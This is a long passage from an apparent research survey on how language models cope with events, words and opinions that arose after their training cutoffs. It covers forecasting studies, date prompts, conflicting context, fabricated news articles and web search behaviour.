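An experimenter can measure a model's surprisal from outside, but the model's answers need not reflect it. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, asked a small model of Classical Chinese to explain some modern inventions. It described the internet in the language of Qing officials discussing manufacturing quotas, artificial intelligence through Buddhist ideas of wisdom and karma, and Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade. The grammar was flawless, and nothing in the answers signalled that the words were unfamiliar. The model put each invention into the nearest old category. The same might happen to the Quorates if a model met them in a letter that nobody explained.

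The same gap appears in talkie. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks ...* (2026) reports its answer that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though the answer also warned of "smouldering animosities" in Europe. This is a respectable forecast for 1930, but talkie's weights also contain leaked details of that war. Those details did not prevent this answer, which shows that a fact in the weights can affect the answer to one question and have no visible effect on another.

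The model talkie, when asked about 2026, predicted that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days, although the fastest liners of 1930 already took about five. It had apparently blended the periods in its corpus, much of which was Victorian, rather than learning the state of the world at its cutoff. If modern models blend periods in the same way, their picture of a fast-changing subject will be older than their cutoff suggests.

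Vintage models can make limited use of an unfamiliar idea if given examples. Levine and colleagues tested a series of these models on problems in Python, a programming language from long after 1930, with a few working programs in the context. Each model had 100 attempts per problem. The vintage models did far worse than modern ones of the same design, but they improved slowly with size. In one success, talkie received a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

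All the correct answers were this simple, either one-line programs or small changes to an example. They still count against the strictest reading of the zero-prior argument, that a model could not make any sense of a kind of text absent from its training. The parts were familiar, since ciphers and subtraction are much older than computers, and the examples showed how to combine them.

A much harder test would be whether a vintage model can discover something. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) reports that he would treat success as proof of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans.

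Early attempts at this kind of test have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift and observations that had puzzled physicists. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it usually just imitated the language of old physics.

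Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that the obstacle is one of principle, because language models can find patterns in data and deduce consequences from premises but lack a mechanism for inventing new premises when data is scarce. The failures of small vintage models are poor evidence for such a general claim. 张 also reports that in May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this real conceptual progress, though it drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature.

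Recognising a new development requires much less than passing Hassabis's test. Most people who understand general relativity could never have invented it, and a model that failed to discover the theory might still follow an explanation of it.

### Forecasts on either side of the cutoff

Current models have only a short stretch of history after their cutoffs, but forecasting questions make good use of it because each one has a definite answer. The usual measure of a forecast's error is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

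B = (p − y)²

A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions were settled before any of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest after all of them. The models' average score, where lower is better, was about 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. To check whether the later questions were simply harder, the researchers scored the forecasts people made in the first two weeks after each question opened. People did almost equally well on both sets, scoring 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones.

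The models thus scored well on the earlier questions because their training data contained the answers. On the later questions they did little better than chance, but so did people, even though they could read the news at the time. Scores fell after the cutoff because the models had to predict the answers instead of recalling them, so the drop doesn't show that models are unusually bad at forecasting.

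A comparison of two models supports this reading. GPT-5.1's training data ends in September 2024, and its error jumped by about 0.13 at that point. DeepSeek-V3.2's error jumped by about 0.17 around the turn of the year, when its data ends. On questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, between the two cutoffs, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an error of 0.136, against 0.204 for GPT-5.1. If the world had merely become less predictable that autumn, both models should have done badly.

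Li and colleagues mainly studied "simulated ignorance", which means telling a model to ignore what it knows from after a given date. Forecasting researchers would like this to work because it would let them test models on any past event. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of the gap between earlier and later questions. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because heavily reported events affect the weights more.

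Asking models to reason step by step did not close the gap. Models trained specifically for reasoning had larger gaps than the others, although almost 99% of their written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the permitted date. Other models sometimes used later information openly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% to a new country joining NATO in 2023, citing ratifications it was supposed to ignore. It had no answer to recall when asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025, so it used an average of one signing a month to estimate a probability of 67%. No country signed that month.

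This is a serious problem for studying how a model would have responded to a past upheaval. The model may appear to work out how a war or an election would go when it is actually using the outcome, and its reasoning will often not reveal this. The experiment did not test how a model's forecast changes once it receives later news.

### New words

Social change often shows up first in vocabulary. For *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 recent Korean words and phrases from sources including newspapers, chat messages, video comments and blogs, and dated each by the earliest use they could find. They tested 21 models with training cutoffs between 2021 and 2026, separating the words that appeared before each model's cutoff from those that appeared after.

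Three of the tasks test understanding by asking the model to define a word, choose which of four words fits a gap in a sentence, or identify how a word was formed, for example by joining two whole words or abbreviating a phrase. The table gives average accuracy for the 13 commercial models.

| Task | What the model receives | Words from before its cutoff | Words from after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
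| Define the word | The word alone | 34.7% | 11.1% |
| Define the word | The word and one sentence that uses it | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| Fill the gap | A sentence and four options | 91.1% | 83.3% |
| Say how the word was formed | The word alone | 53.9% | 48.5% |
| Say how the word was formed | The word and its definition | 57.2% | 59.3% |

Models' accuracy at defining words declines gradually as the words get newer. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training data runs to February 2026, correctly defined 69% of the words from 2020 that the researchers had found on the web, 57% of those from 2024, 42% of those from 2025 and 26% of those from 2026. Five models that the researchers examined more closely each defined only 13 to 30% of the words that appeared in their own cutoff year. One reason is that new words are still rare. Words that had been around longer at a model's cutoff had more mentions in the researchers'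 own collection of texts, and models did better on words with more mentions. Models still did better on older words after the researchers accounted for the number of mentions, but the collection only roughly matches the models' training data.

Models can sometimes define a word that was not in their training data by working out its meaning from its parts. The Korean for "heat-wave pauper" joins two ordinary words, so a reader can guess what it means. *Gapbunssa*, meaning a sudden awkward silence, keeps only one syllable from each of three words, which makes it much harder to guess. Among words from after the cutoff, commercial models defined 19.5% of the most transparent ones and only 1.9% of the most opaque. This suggests that the models inferred meanings from the parts, since leaked training data should have helped with opaque words too.

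A single sentence of context helped a great deal, but the models still couldn't correctly define about two-thirds of the later words. The high scores on the gap-filling task are weaker evidence of understanding, because a model can often eliminate three wrong options without knowing what the right one means. With web search, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on 46 words newer than its training data rose from 22% to 72%. Nine of the 46 words were missed by all three models that the researchers tested with search.

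In the last two rows of the table, supplying a word's definition improved models' analysis of later words by 10.8 percentage points but of earlier words by only 3.3. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model already has an analysis of a familiar word, which the correct definition does not change. This is at most part of the explanation, because some of the remaining errors fall where human annotators also disagree. If their explanation is right, a model may learn an entirely new name from context more easily than a familiar one it has misunderstood.

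KoAGE also tests whether models name new things for themselves. In a simulated group chat, four copies of a model discussed a situation that had no established name. In a comparison of three models, the groups seldom settled on a name unprompted, doing so in only 8 to 24% of sessions. They did so in 88 to 94% of sessions when given a realistic community setting and a reminder that Korean speakers form new words.

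The study's design limits what can be learned from it about recognition. Kim and colleagues counted "don't know" as a wrong answer, so the accuracy figures do not separate models that admit ignorance from those that invent a meaning. They also left out old words that have gained new senses, as many political terms do, because it is hard to date when a new sense becomes established.

### Opinions that moved after training

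Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. An early study, *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-Based Political Issue Polling* (Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier, 2023), gave ChatGPT the age, sex, politics and other characteristics of imaginary Americans and asked how each would answer a policy question. The simulated answers matched a large real survey well on subjects such as abortion bans and the Supreme Court, especially in how opinion divided along party lines, where correlations were typically above 0.85.

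ChatGPT's answers matched public opinion poorly on American involvement in the war in Ukraine. Russia's full-scale invasion came after the model's training data ended, and Sanders and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT overgeneralised from older issues. Democrats became firmer supporters of aid to Ukraine than Republicans, but a model that generalised from the Iraq war, which Republicans had supported more, would predict the opposite.

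That version of ChatGPT is obsolete, but later work found related problems. In *United in Diversity?* (2024), von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues gave three models background information on about 26,000 eligible voters and asked them to predict each person's vote in the 2024 European Parliament elections. The predictions largely failed. Their accuracy varied between countries and languages and depended on detailed information about each person's attitudes, because age, job and region were not enough. Since accuracy varied so much by country, the age of the training data cannot fully explain the failures.

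*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable result. The researchers asked GPT-4 to predict how much messages and other treatments had shifted Americans' answers in survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, and they were just as accurate for experiments still unpublished when its training data ended.

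These findings would fit together if a model's accuracy depends on whether opinions still divide people as they did before. A model can predict answers it has never seen when people respond to a new message much as they responded to similar ones. It does badly when a new issue divides people along different lines, and its output doesn't show the difference. The simulated Americans gave opinions on Ukraine as readily as on abortion. A pollster who relied on them would therefore be most misled when opinion had changed, which is also when a poll would be most useful.

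### The value-lock argument

Bender, Gebru and colleagues pointed out in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that social movements deliberately change language to challenge the accepted account of events. A model trained before such a change reproduces the older account, and products built on the model spread it. Bender and colleagues called this risk "value-lock". They also thought retraining large models often enough to keep up was probably too expensive even for big companies.

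Bender and colleagues give the example of Black Lives Matter, the movement against police violence towards Black people. As it grew, Wikipedia's editors covered new shootings faster and also wrote or revised articles about earlier ones, so the movement changed how people described events from years before. A test that uses only events from after the cutoff would miss this kind of change, because the old event is in the training data and only the later understanding of it is missing. They add that movements with little press coverage may never reach the training data, however recent the data is.

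The claim about cost is the most out of date. The OpenAI models that Kim and colleagues tested have training data running to September 2024, August 2025 and February 2026, so gaps between updates are now often less than a year. But their results suggest that a recent cutoff is not enough, since models could define so few of the words from their own cutoff year. Colloquial words, which are closer to the language of a young movement, were also harder for models than institutional ones. Among words from before the cutoff, commercial models defined 37% of institutional terms and 27% of colloquial ones. Much of that difference comes from the many opaque abbreviations in colloquial Korean.

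Another reply is that developers can change a model's values without retraining it from scratch. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society with Values-Targeted Datasets*, shifted the behaviour of GPT-3 with fewer than a hundred carefully written examples. Bender and colleagues had already considered fine-tuning and objected that someone would still have to find suitable examples and check that the model had taken up the new framing. Fine-tuning also lets the developer decide which movements warrant an update.

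The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg objected on different grounds in a 2021 critique of the paper. He argued that Bender and colleagues assume a good model reflects the world as they think it should be, and that they should have acknowledged the alternative that a model may legitimately reflect language as people use it. This is a fair criticism of the word "value-lock", which implies that the newer view is better. But it doesn't refute the factual claim, because a model can be equally out of date about a new religious or nationalist movement. A model whose language is several years old also falls short of reflecting language as people use it.

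The argument therefore holds up better as a claim about delay than about permanent locking. The length of the delay probably depends at least as much on how much people write about a movement, and in what kind of language, as on when training stops. There is still little direct evidence. Vintage models may not be ideal for studying old values, because later attitudes are much harder to spot in them than wrong dates. Luo and colleagues warn that attitudes from after 1913 could have leaked into TypewriterLM without their tests detecting them.

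## What changes when the news is put in the prompt

News in the prompt can update a model's answers only if the model treats it as true and uses it. The simplest piece of news is today's date.

### Telling a model the date

A wrong date can make true news look improbable, as in the example of the coup, and deployed models do get the date wrong. Google's Gemini 3 once insisted to a user that it was still 2024. Developers often supply the date in the system prompt, the text that comes before the user's first message. In many recent open models, software automatically inserts the current date there, as Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh report in *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026).

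It is less clear what a model does with the date. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured in two ways which year a model treats as the current one. The first uses verb tense. A model usually continues "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2040 there" with "is", "are" or "will". The year at which the balance tips is the implied year:

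implied year = the first year y for which P(was, were | "In y there") < P(is, are, will | "In y there")

The second measure is the stated year, the average answer to ten prompts such as "Write a story about the current year, starting with the current year."

The implied year comes from pretraining. In 13 base models, it differed from the actual cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for an earlier method based on surprisal. It was too early for eight of the models and too late for one, which fits the thin coverage of the last months before a cutoff. OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training data, has two pretraining stages. In the version with about a billion weights, the implied year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the second stage. Counting phrases like "In 2019 there was" in each stage's text gave a similar rise, from 2020 to 2024, so the implied year probably reflects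 how often such phrases occur.

The year a model states comes from post-training. Before post-training, the same small model gave answers that averaged 2011 and varied by about 15 years from prompt to prompt. After training on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers left out every conversation that contained a year, it answered 2021 every time, and when they added 200 to every year, it answered 2223. So this training teaches a model to answer consistently, and the dates in the conversations largely determine the answer.

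Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to move both years to a new target. They put "The current year is ..." in the system prompt, using each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. They also tried fine-tuning and editing the weights directly, with eight target years for each method.

| What the researchers changed | Stated year | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt | Matched 94.6% of 351 targets | Matched 1.7% |
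| The years in the fine-tuning conversations | Within one year of all eight targets | Within three years of three targets |
| The weights, aiming at the stated year | Matched all eight targets | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| The weights, aiming at the implied year | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years of all eight targets |

The 94.6% figure is for a model that had been fine-tuned with such a sentence in its prompts. Without that training, the stated year matched in 50.7% of cases. The prompt also did not reliably change the implied year in nine models from two other developers. It worked best on Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights, which gave the right implied year for 53.3% of targets and the right stated year for all of them. In some of the nine, the stated year was also hard to change. Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights gave the right stated year for only 29.6% of targets and the right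 implied year for 25.6%.

These results, along with evidence from inside the model, count against the idea that a model contains a single current year that an instruction could update. The researchers could switch the tense of the next word by replacing one component of the model's internal activity at the point where it processed the year, but they found no consistent pathway that produced the year the model stated.

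These results don't show that the model "really believes" it is 2023 whatever it says. The tense that follows "In 2025 there" is a habit of phrasing, and a person can write last year's date on a cheque in January while knowing what year it is. Most of the target years were also absurd. The implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so the prompt could succeed only for targets in that range, and it did so for six of the 351 (1.7%). One of the six was 2029, so the low rate is weak evidence about the ordinary case of a date one or two years after the cutoff.

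A more useful test is whether a date changes a model's answers about the world. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes four open models that sometimes named a former office-holder even though other prompts showed that they had also learned the successor's name. Putting a date at the start of the prompt led the models to give the successor's name in 61 to 81% of these cases. A date can thus help a model choose among facts it already has. If the change came after the training cutoff, the model has no newer name to choose, and a date can at most indicate that the old one may be wrong.

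Changing the date in the prompt can also change answers to questions that have nothing to do with time. Zahran and colleagues gave six models tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions, and varied only the date in the system prompt. Switching between two plausible dates from 2024 to 2026 changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Overall accuracy moved by only about two percentage points, because most of the changes cancelled out. Even moving the date by one day changed 4.3% of answers. A change in a single answer when the date changes is therefore weak evidence that the model reasoned about the date.

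### Revising a forecast when news arrives

A model may accept a piece of news and still make poor use of it. Forecasting questions can reveal this, because relevant news should change the probability by some amount in a particular direction. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built a test from 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no question and a news item. The questions came from Metaculus and had at least 100 forecasts each. The researchers treated new comments under a question as signs that news might have arrived, then searched articles from the preceding week for the one closest in meaning to the comment.

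Each model answered twice. The first prompt gave the date the question opened, and the second gave the news item and its date. The researchers compared the change in the model's forecast, Δp, with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period, Δh. They did not use the final outcome for this comparison because a forecaster who raises a probability from 60% to 65% on modestly good news has reasoned well even if the event never happens.

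The models matched the direction of the crowd's revision (up, down or no change) in only 22 to 35% of cases, while random guessing among the three would match in 33%. When asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model matched the crowd in 49% of cases. Judging which way a report should move a forecast therefore seems easier for these models than giving two consistent numbers. The scoring of the two numbers was also strict, because a model that gave the same probability twice got no credit even if the crowd had moved only from 60% to 61%.

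Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models moved much too little. They measured size by the average of (Δp − Δh)², which was between 0.023 and 0.027, or a typical gap of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This average is the same whether a model moves too little or too much by the same amount. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) also points out that the paper's main text does not directly compare how far models and people moved. The conclusion may still be right, because the larger models favoured "no change" when they had to choose a direction.

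News also took the models further from the crowd. For calibration, the researchers calculated how much the squared distance between the model's forecast p and the crowd's forecast h changed between the first answer (0) and the second (1):

change in calibration = average of [(p₁ − h₁)² − (p₀ − h₀)²]

A negative value would mean that the news had brought the two closer, but the value was positive for every model, at about 0.02. The researchers had rescaled the crowd's probabilities so that a probability of 1 became 0.73, so part of the distance at either date may come from the difference in scales.

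The best model's score for direction fell from 49% to 44% when the prompt included all the earlier news items as well as the latest one. One possible remedy is to have the model keep a running summary of what it has learned. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting program that adds a probability and a short summary of the evidence to its history, and the model updates both at each step. The program did better on 400 past questions than the leading methods it was compared with.

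Yuan and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones behave differently. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly followed market prices when given them, though they tended to avoid very high or very low probabilities. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news improved some forecasts and worsened others, partly because models gave too much weight to rumours and the latest reports.

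The newest models can change their forecasts substantially in response to a single article in the prompt. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, placed an invented article among four real news passages and compared forecasts with and without it. Across GPT-5.6 and two other models, the article reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had pointed the other way, and 74% of those on prediction-market questions. Some of these reversals were due to chance, since 17% of such stock forecasts also reversed when the researchers reran them without the article.

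A genuine article in the same position changed far fewer decisions than an invented one, 22% against 64% on stocks. The invented articles addressed the exact question, while the genuine ones were other news from the same two weeks and probably mattered less to it, so the gap does not mean that models prefer invented news. The comparison suggests that current models respond strongly to a report that bears directly on the question, whether or not it is true.

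### Accepting true news and resisting false evidence

Claims that are already true or false allow a stricter test than forecasts. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, had seven models judge claims first from memory and then with evidence in the context. They took 3,995 true claims about events of 2024 and 2025 from Wikipedia's current-events pages, with evidence from the sources Wikipedia cites. They kept only claims about events after the models' cutoffs that the models had misjudged from memory, so the models' stored knowledge was either outdated or missing.

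To test for the opposite error, they took older claims from fact-checking collections and supplied evidence in which they had replaced key names or changed the meaning. The last column below gives the share of correct verdicts that this false evidence overturned, calculated from the rates of correct verdicts before and after it was supplied.

| Model | True news still judged false, despite accurate evidence | Correct verdicts lost to false evidence |
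|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 45% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 51% |

Llama 3 8B accepted nearly everything. DeepSeek-V3 resisted false evidence best, but it also rejected over two-fifths of the true news. GPT-4o-mini rejected about as much true news as DeepSeek-V3 but lost twice as many correct verdicts to false evidence, so models differ in how well they tell good evidence from bad, not only in how readily they accept it. The columns use different claims, and every claim in the news set was true, which favours any model inclined to answer "true" once it has some evidence.

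Sun and colleagues also asked each model for its verdict from memory several times, and called a wrong verdict confident if it was the same every time. Five of the seven models accepted true news more often when their earlier verdicts had varied. DeepSeek-V3, for example, accepted 68% of the evidence in those cases and 47% when it had been confidently wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B showed the opposite pattern.

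A model that readily accepts new information also does not necessarily correct its old mistakes. When Llama 3 8B had been consistently wrong, accurate evidence changed its verdict on 95% of the new claims but only 31% of the older ones. For Phi-4, it changed the verdict on 24% of the new claims and 43% of the older ones. These models are now old, and the largest Llama 3 model struck a much better balance than the smaller ones.

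### When the context contradicts stored knowledge

Earlier studies seemed to disagree about how often models follow a document that contradicts their stored answer. In one, models kept the stored answer about 47% of the time, and in another they followed the document about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to the documents. The first study replaced a name in an existing passage, which left other details that no longer fitted, while the second used fluent, consistent text.

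Jeripity Venkata put a false one-sentence answer before each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. The rates fell to about 85% when the models first answered from memory and then received the sentence as a new, conflicting source. In that setting, models followed the sentence less often on subjects whose Wikipedia pages have more readers. If the same holds for news, a model is more likely to accept news supplied before a question than a correction made after it has answered, especially when the outdated fact is well known.

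The wording of the request also affects how often models follow the false sentence. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Without that instruction, a high rate partly reflects a reasonable reading of the request, since people who put a statement before a question usually want the model to use it.

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) use the term "context compliance" for cases where the context controls a model's answer even though it conflicts with what the model has stored. As a worst case, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 questions, each with a common misconception as its only source, and the model answered 15.0% correctly. They then had the model write down the answer the context supports and the answer it would give from memory, compare the two, find the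 premise behind any conflict, and decide. This raised accuracy on the misconceptions to 62.0%.

On a larger set of questions, the procedure raised accuracy with misleading passages from 63.0% to 78.1% but lowered accuracy with sound passages from 84.9% to 67.2%. If one passage in ten were misleading, the procedure would lower overall accuracy from about 83% to 68%.

It would probably do even worse with news, because one step has the model check whether the conflicting premise violates established history or science. That check makes sense for a claim about cracking knuckles and arthritis, but a report that Velland has abolished its monarchy conflicts with established history because it reports a change.

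### News that the model cannot check

The main difficulty is that a model has little to check a report against if the event happened after its training cutoff. Lai and Huang (2026) measured this in *FutureBench* with 3,629 questions about dated events. For each question, they prepared one passage supporting the right answer and another supporting a plausible false one. In the standard prompt, they warned the model that the passage might be wrong and told it to give the answer it believed correct.

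| Model | False answer adopted, events before the cutoff | False answer adopted, events after the cutoff | Right answer given from a true passage, events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 86.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 86.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | 71.6% | 71.6% |

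For later events, most of the models adopted false answers at least as often as true ones, so their acceptance of a passage was almost no evidence that it was true. A person with no access to news might do little better, because the passages named no source and there was no second report to compare them with. The results show how much a model depends on named sources and second reports, but not how well it would use them.

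Changing the instructions mostly traded resistance to false passages against use of true ones. One prompt told the model to check whether the passage was trustworthy, but also to treat it as the main basis for its decision. On later events, this lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's adoption of false answers from 71.6% to 60.9% and its accuracy with true passages from 71.6% to 56.0%. Both drops occurred mainly because the model declined to answer more often. On earlier events, the same prompt backfired, raising o4-mini's adoption of false answers from 33.9% to 87.0%.

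A different prompt warned of deliberately misleading passages and told the model to put its own knowledge first. This worked well for earlier events. All five models tested adopted fewer false answers, and their accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point. The prompt did little for later events, where the model had no knowledge to put first. Lai and Huang tested these only on o4-mini with a subset of the questions, and adoption of false answers fell from 82.3% to 75.2%.

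Asking a model directly whether an article is fake has a similar weakness. Zhang and Stadie showed four recent models one article at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the invented articles but also 46% of the genuine ones. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that an article is invented by about 2.1. If one article in a hundred were invented, a flagged article would have only about a 2% chance of being invented.

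When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of five articles was invented, though, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. But in ordinary forecasts, they questioned the invented event in their written reasoning in only 4 to 6% of cases. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes a comparable result by Wallat and colleagues, who gave models statements that conflicted with their stored knowledge. In their reasoning, the models raised the possibility that a fact had changed when it really had, and almost never when it was stable, but this rarely affected their final answer.

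A model would therefore do better to consider how often facts of this kind change, how long ago its training ended, who published the report and whether others confirm it, rather than always accepting or always rejecting the report. The experiments suggest that models can supply some of this information when prompted for it. They provide much less evidence on whether models weigh sources well, since most of them used unsigned passages. Search results add another problem because their sources can contradict one another.

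### What the context cannot do

Even a model that judged every report perfectly would lose the news in its context when the conversation ended. If a product saves the news as a note, the model has to process that note again in every later conversation. *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this repeated processing as a drawback of supplying information when a model is in use. A developer who wants a million conversations to take account of a new government has to include the news in each one.

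News also has to share limited space with everything else in the context. A million tokens holds perhaps a thousand newspaper articles, far fewer than one country's newspapers publish in a year. This limit matters little for a change of prime minister, which takes one sentence to report, but it matters more for a pattern that no longer holds, because the evidence may be scattered over hundreds of articles that don't mention the change itself.

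*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of two Qwen models that drew on a store of saved statements, some of them out of date. Accuracy fell as the models received more statements in the prompt, even when the latest correct one was among them. Accuracy also fell when an obsolete statement replaced an unrelated one, and in every error this caused, the model gave the old value. The tests used invented updates that often contradicted familiar facts, which may have made the models more likely to give the old values.

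Real news often includes the obsolete fact alongside the new one. A report that Ines Marr has taken office will usually mention that she succeeds Tomas Orr. *BlindToChange* describes earlier work in which models accepted real corrective documents more often than tests with artificial ones had suggested, but failed more often when their old answer appeared in the text. A short note that names only Marr might therefore work better than the full article, though it would omit the history needed to answer a question about last year.

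Finally, somebody or something has to supply the news, as the researchers did in all these experiments. Someone who asks for help with a letter about the Quorates may not know that the model has never encountered them, and so has no reason to paste in an explanation. *BlindToChange* points out that the system must then recognise that its information may be out of date and search for newer information.

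## Where web search succeeds and fails

A system that searches the web works in several steps, and outdated knowledge can cause errors at each one. In a simple example from the documentation for Anthropic's *web search tool*, a user asks when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model says it will search, produces the query "claude shannon birth date" and receives a list of results ranked by a search engine. It then has to choose which pages to believe before it answers.

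### Deciding to search

Models differ greatly in how often they search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web to answer 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash 584, Grok-4.3 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 825. Developers' instructions explain part of the difference. OpenAI's o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's. But GPT-5.3-chat searched on 169 with o4-mini's instructions, so the model itself seems to matter more.

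More searching did not reliably produce better answers. An automatic grader scored factual accuracy out of 5 on the prompts for which each model had chosen to search. GPT-5.3-chat scored 3.50 with search and 2.81 without it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. Answers to the prompts for which the models chose not to search scored higher still. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they don't need to search, but the higher scores are weak evidence for this because those prompts may have been easier.

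With new developments, the serious mistake is failing to search at all. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' training cutoffs, such as who currently runs a certain company. The models searched for between 87.5% and 93.9% of the questions, and every answer without a search was wrong. The need to search was fairly obvious, because the questions asked about the present and concerned things that often change. A user who asks for help with a letter to Velland's prime minister gives no such hint that a search is needed.

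A model could search when its confidence is low. On questions about facts from before the cutoff, Kale found that models' stated confidence matched their accuracy fairly well when search was off. But a model may be very confident that Tomas Orr is prime minister because much of its training text said so. Its confidence reflects how well it learned the fact, which may have changed since.

Developers can also write rules for when a model should search. The sample instructions in *FutureMind* (2026) require a search for anything later than the model's training cutoff and for any unfamiliar term. The second rule would cover the Quorates only if the model treated the word as unfamiliar. The small Classical Chinese model that explained Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade gave no sign of treating "Bitcoin" as unfamiliar. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tests whether a model can recognise gaps in its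 knowledge by asking it, before it answers, whether it needs help or can answer from what it has already learned.

Another approach is to train models to decide when to search. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) does this for small models, and many recent systems use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to learn when and how to search. The choice of training questions probably matters a good deal. If a model can answer most of them from its weights, it can earn the reward without learning to recognise when its knowledge may be out of date.

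### Wording the query

A model that does search may search for the wrong year. During 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, was adding "2024" to its searches, according to the blog post *Fix Claude Code adding 2024 to web searches* (2025). The post recommends a small add-on that corrects the year before the search runs. This error is hard to spot because the search still returns relevant pages, all supporting last year's answer. It can be worse when the search tool accepts a date range, because an outdated end date excludes every newer page.

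Leaving the date out of a query causes the opposite problem. In one of Kale's examples, a model asked who headed the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016 searched for "OKF CEO" and named a later head. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) reports that ordinary search agents rarely put time limits in their queries about Chinese law, although a question about eligibility for probation can have opposite answers for 2009 and 2023. The paper's own agent, trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded good final answers, consistently included time limits.

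Amani and colleagues also analysed 171,264 conversations that users of four chatbots donated. Most words in the first search queries came from the conversation, and later queries drew increasingly on earlier search results. Only a small share came from the model's own knowledge, but one wrong year can spoil a query. Later queries also named more specific dates, places and people, so an early mistake may narrow the search in the wrong direction.

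Searching again often doesn't help when the first search fails. On Kale's questions about recent changes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 76% of the time after one search and 27% after two. Part of the drop must be because the model searched a second time on the harder questions.

### Ranking the pages

Chatbots receive few results per query, from about 5 on DeepSeek to 14 on ChatGPT in Amani and colleagues' data. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's, so some chatbots might miss a young movement that people discuss mainly on Reddit. Local newspapers are another likely early source, but *Web search in Latin America* (2026) reports that language models use less local and less diverse news than search engines do.

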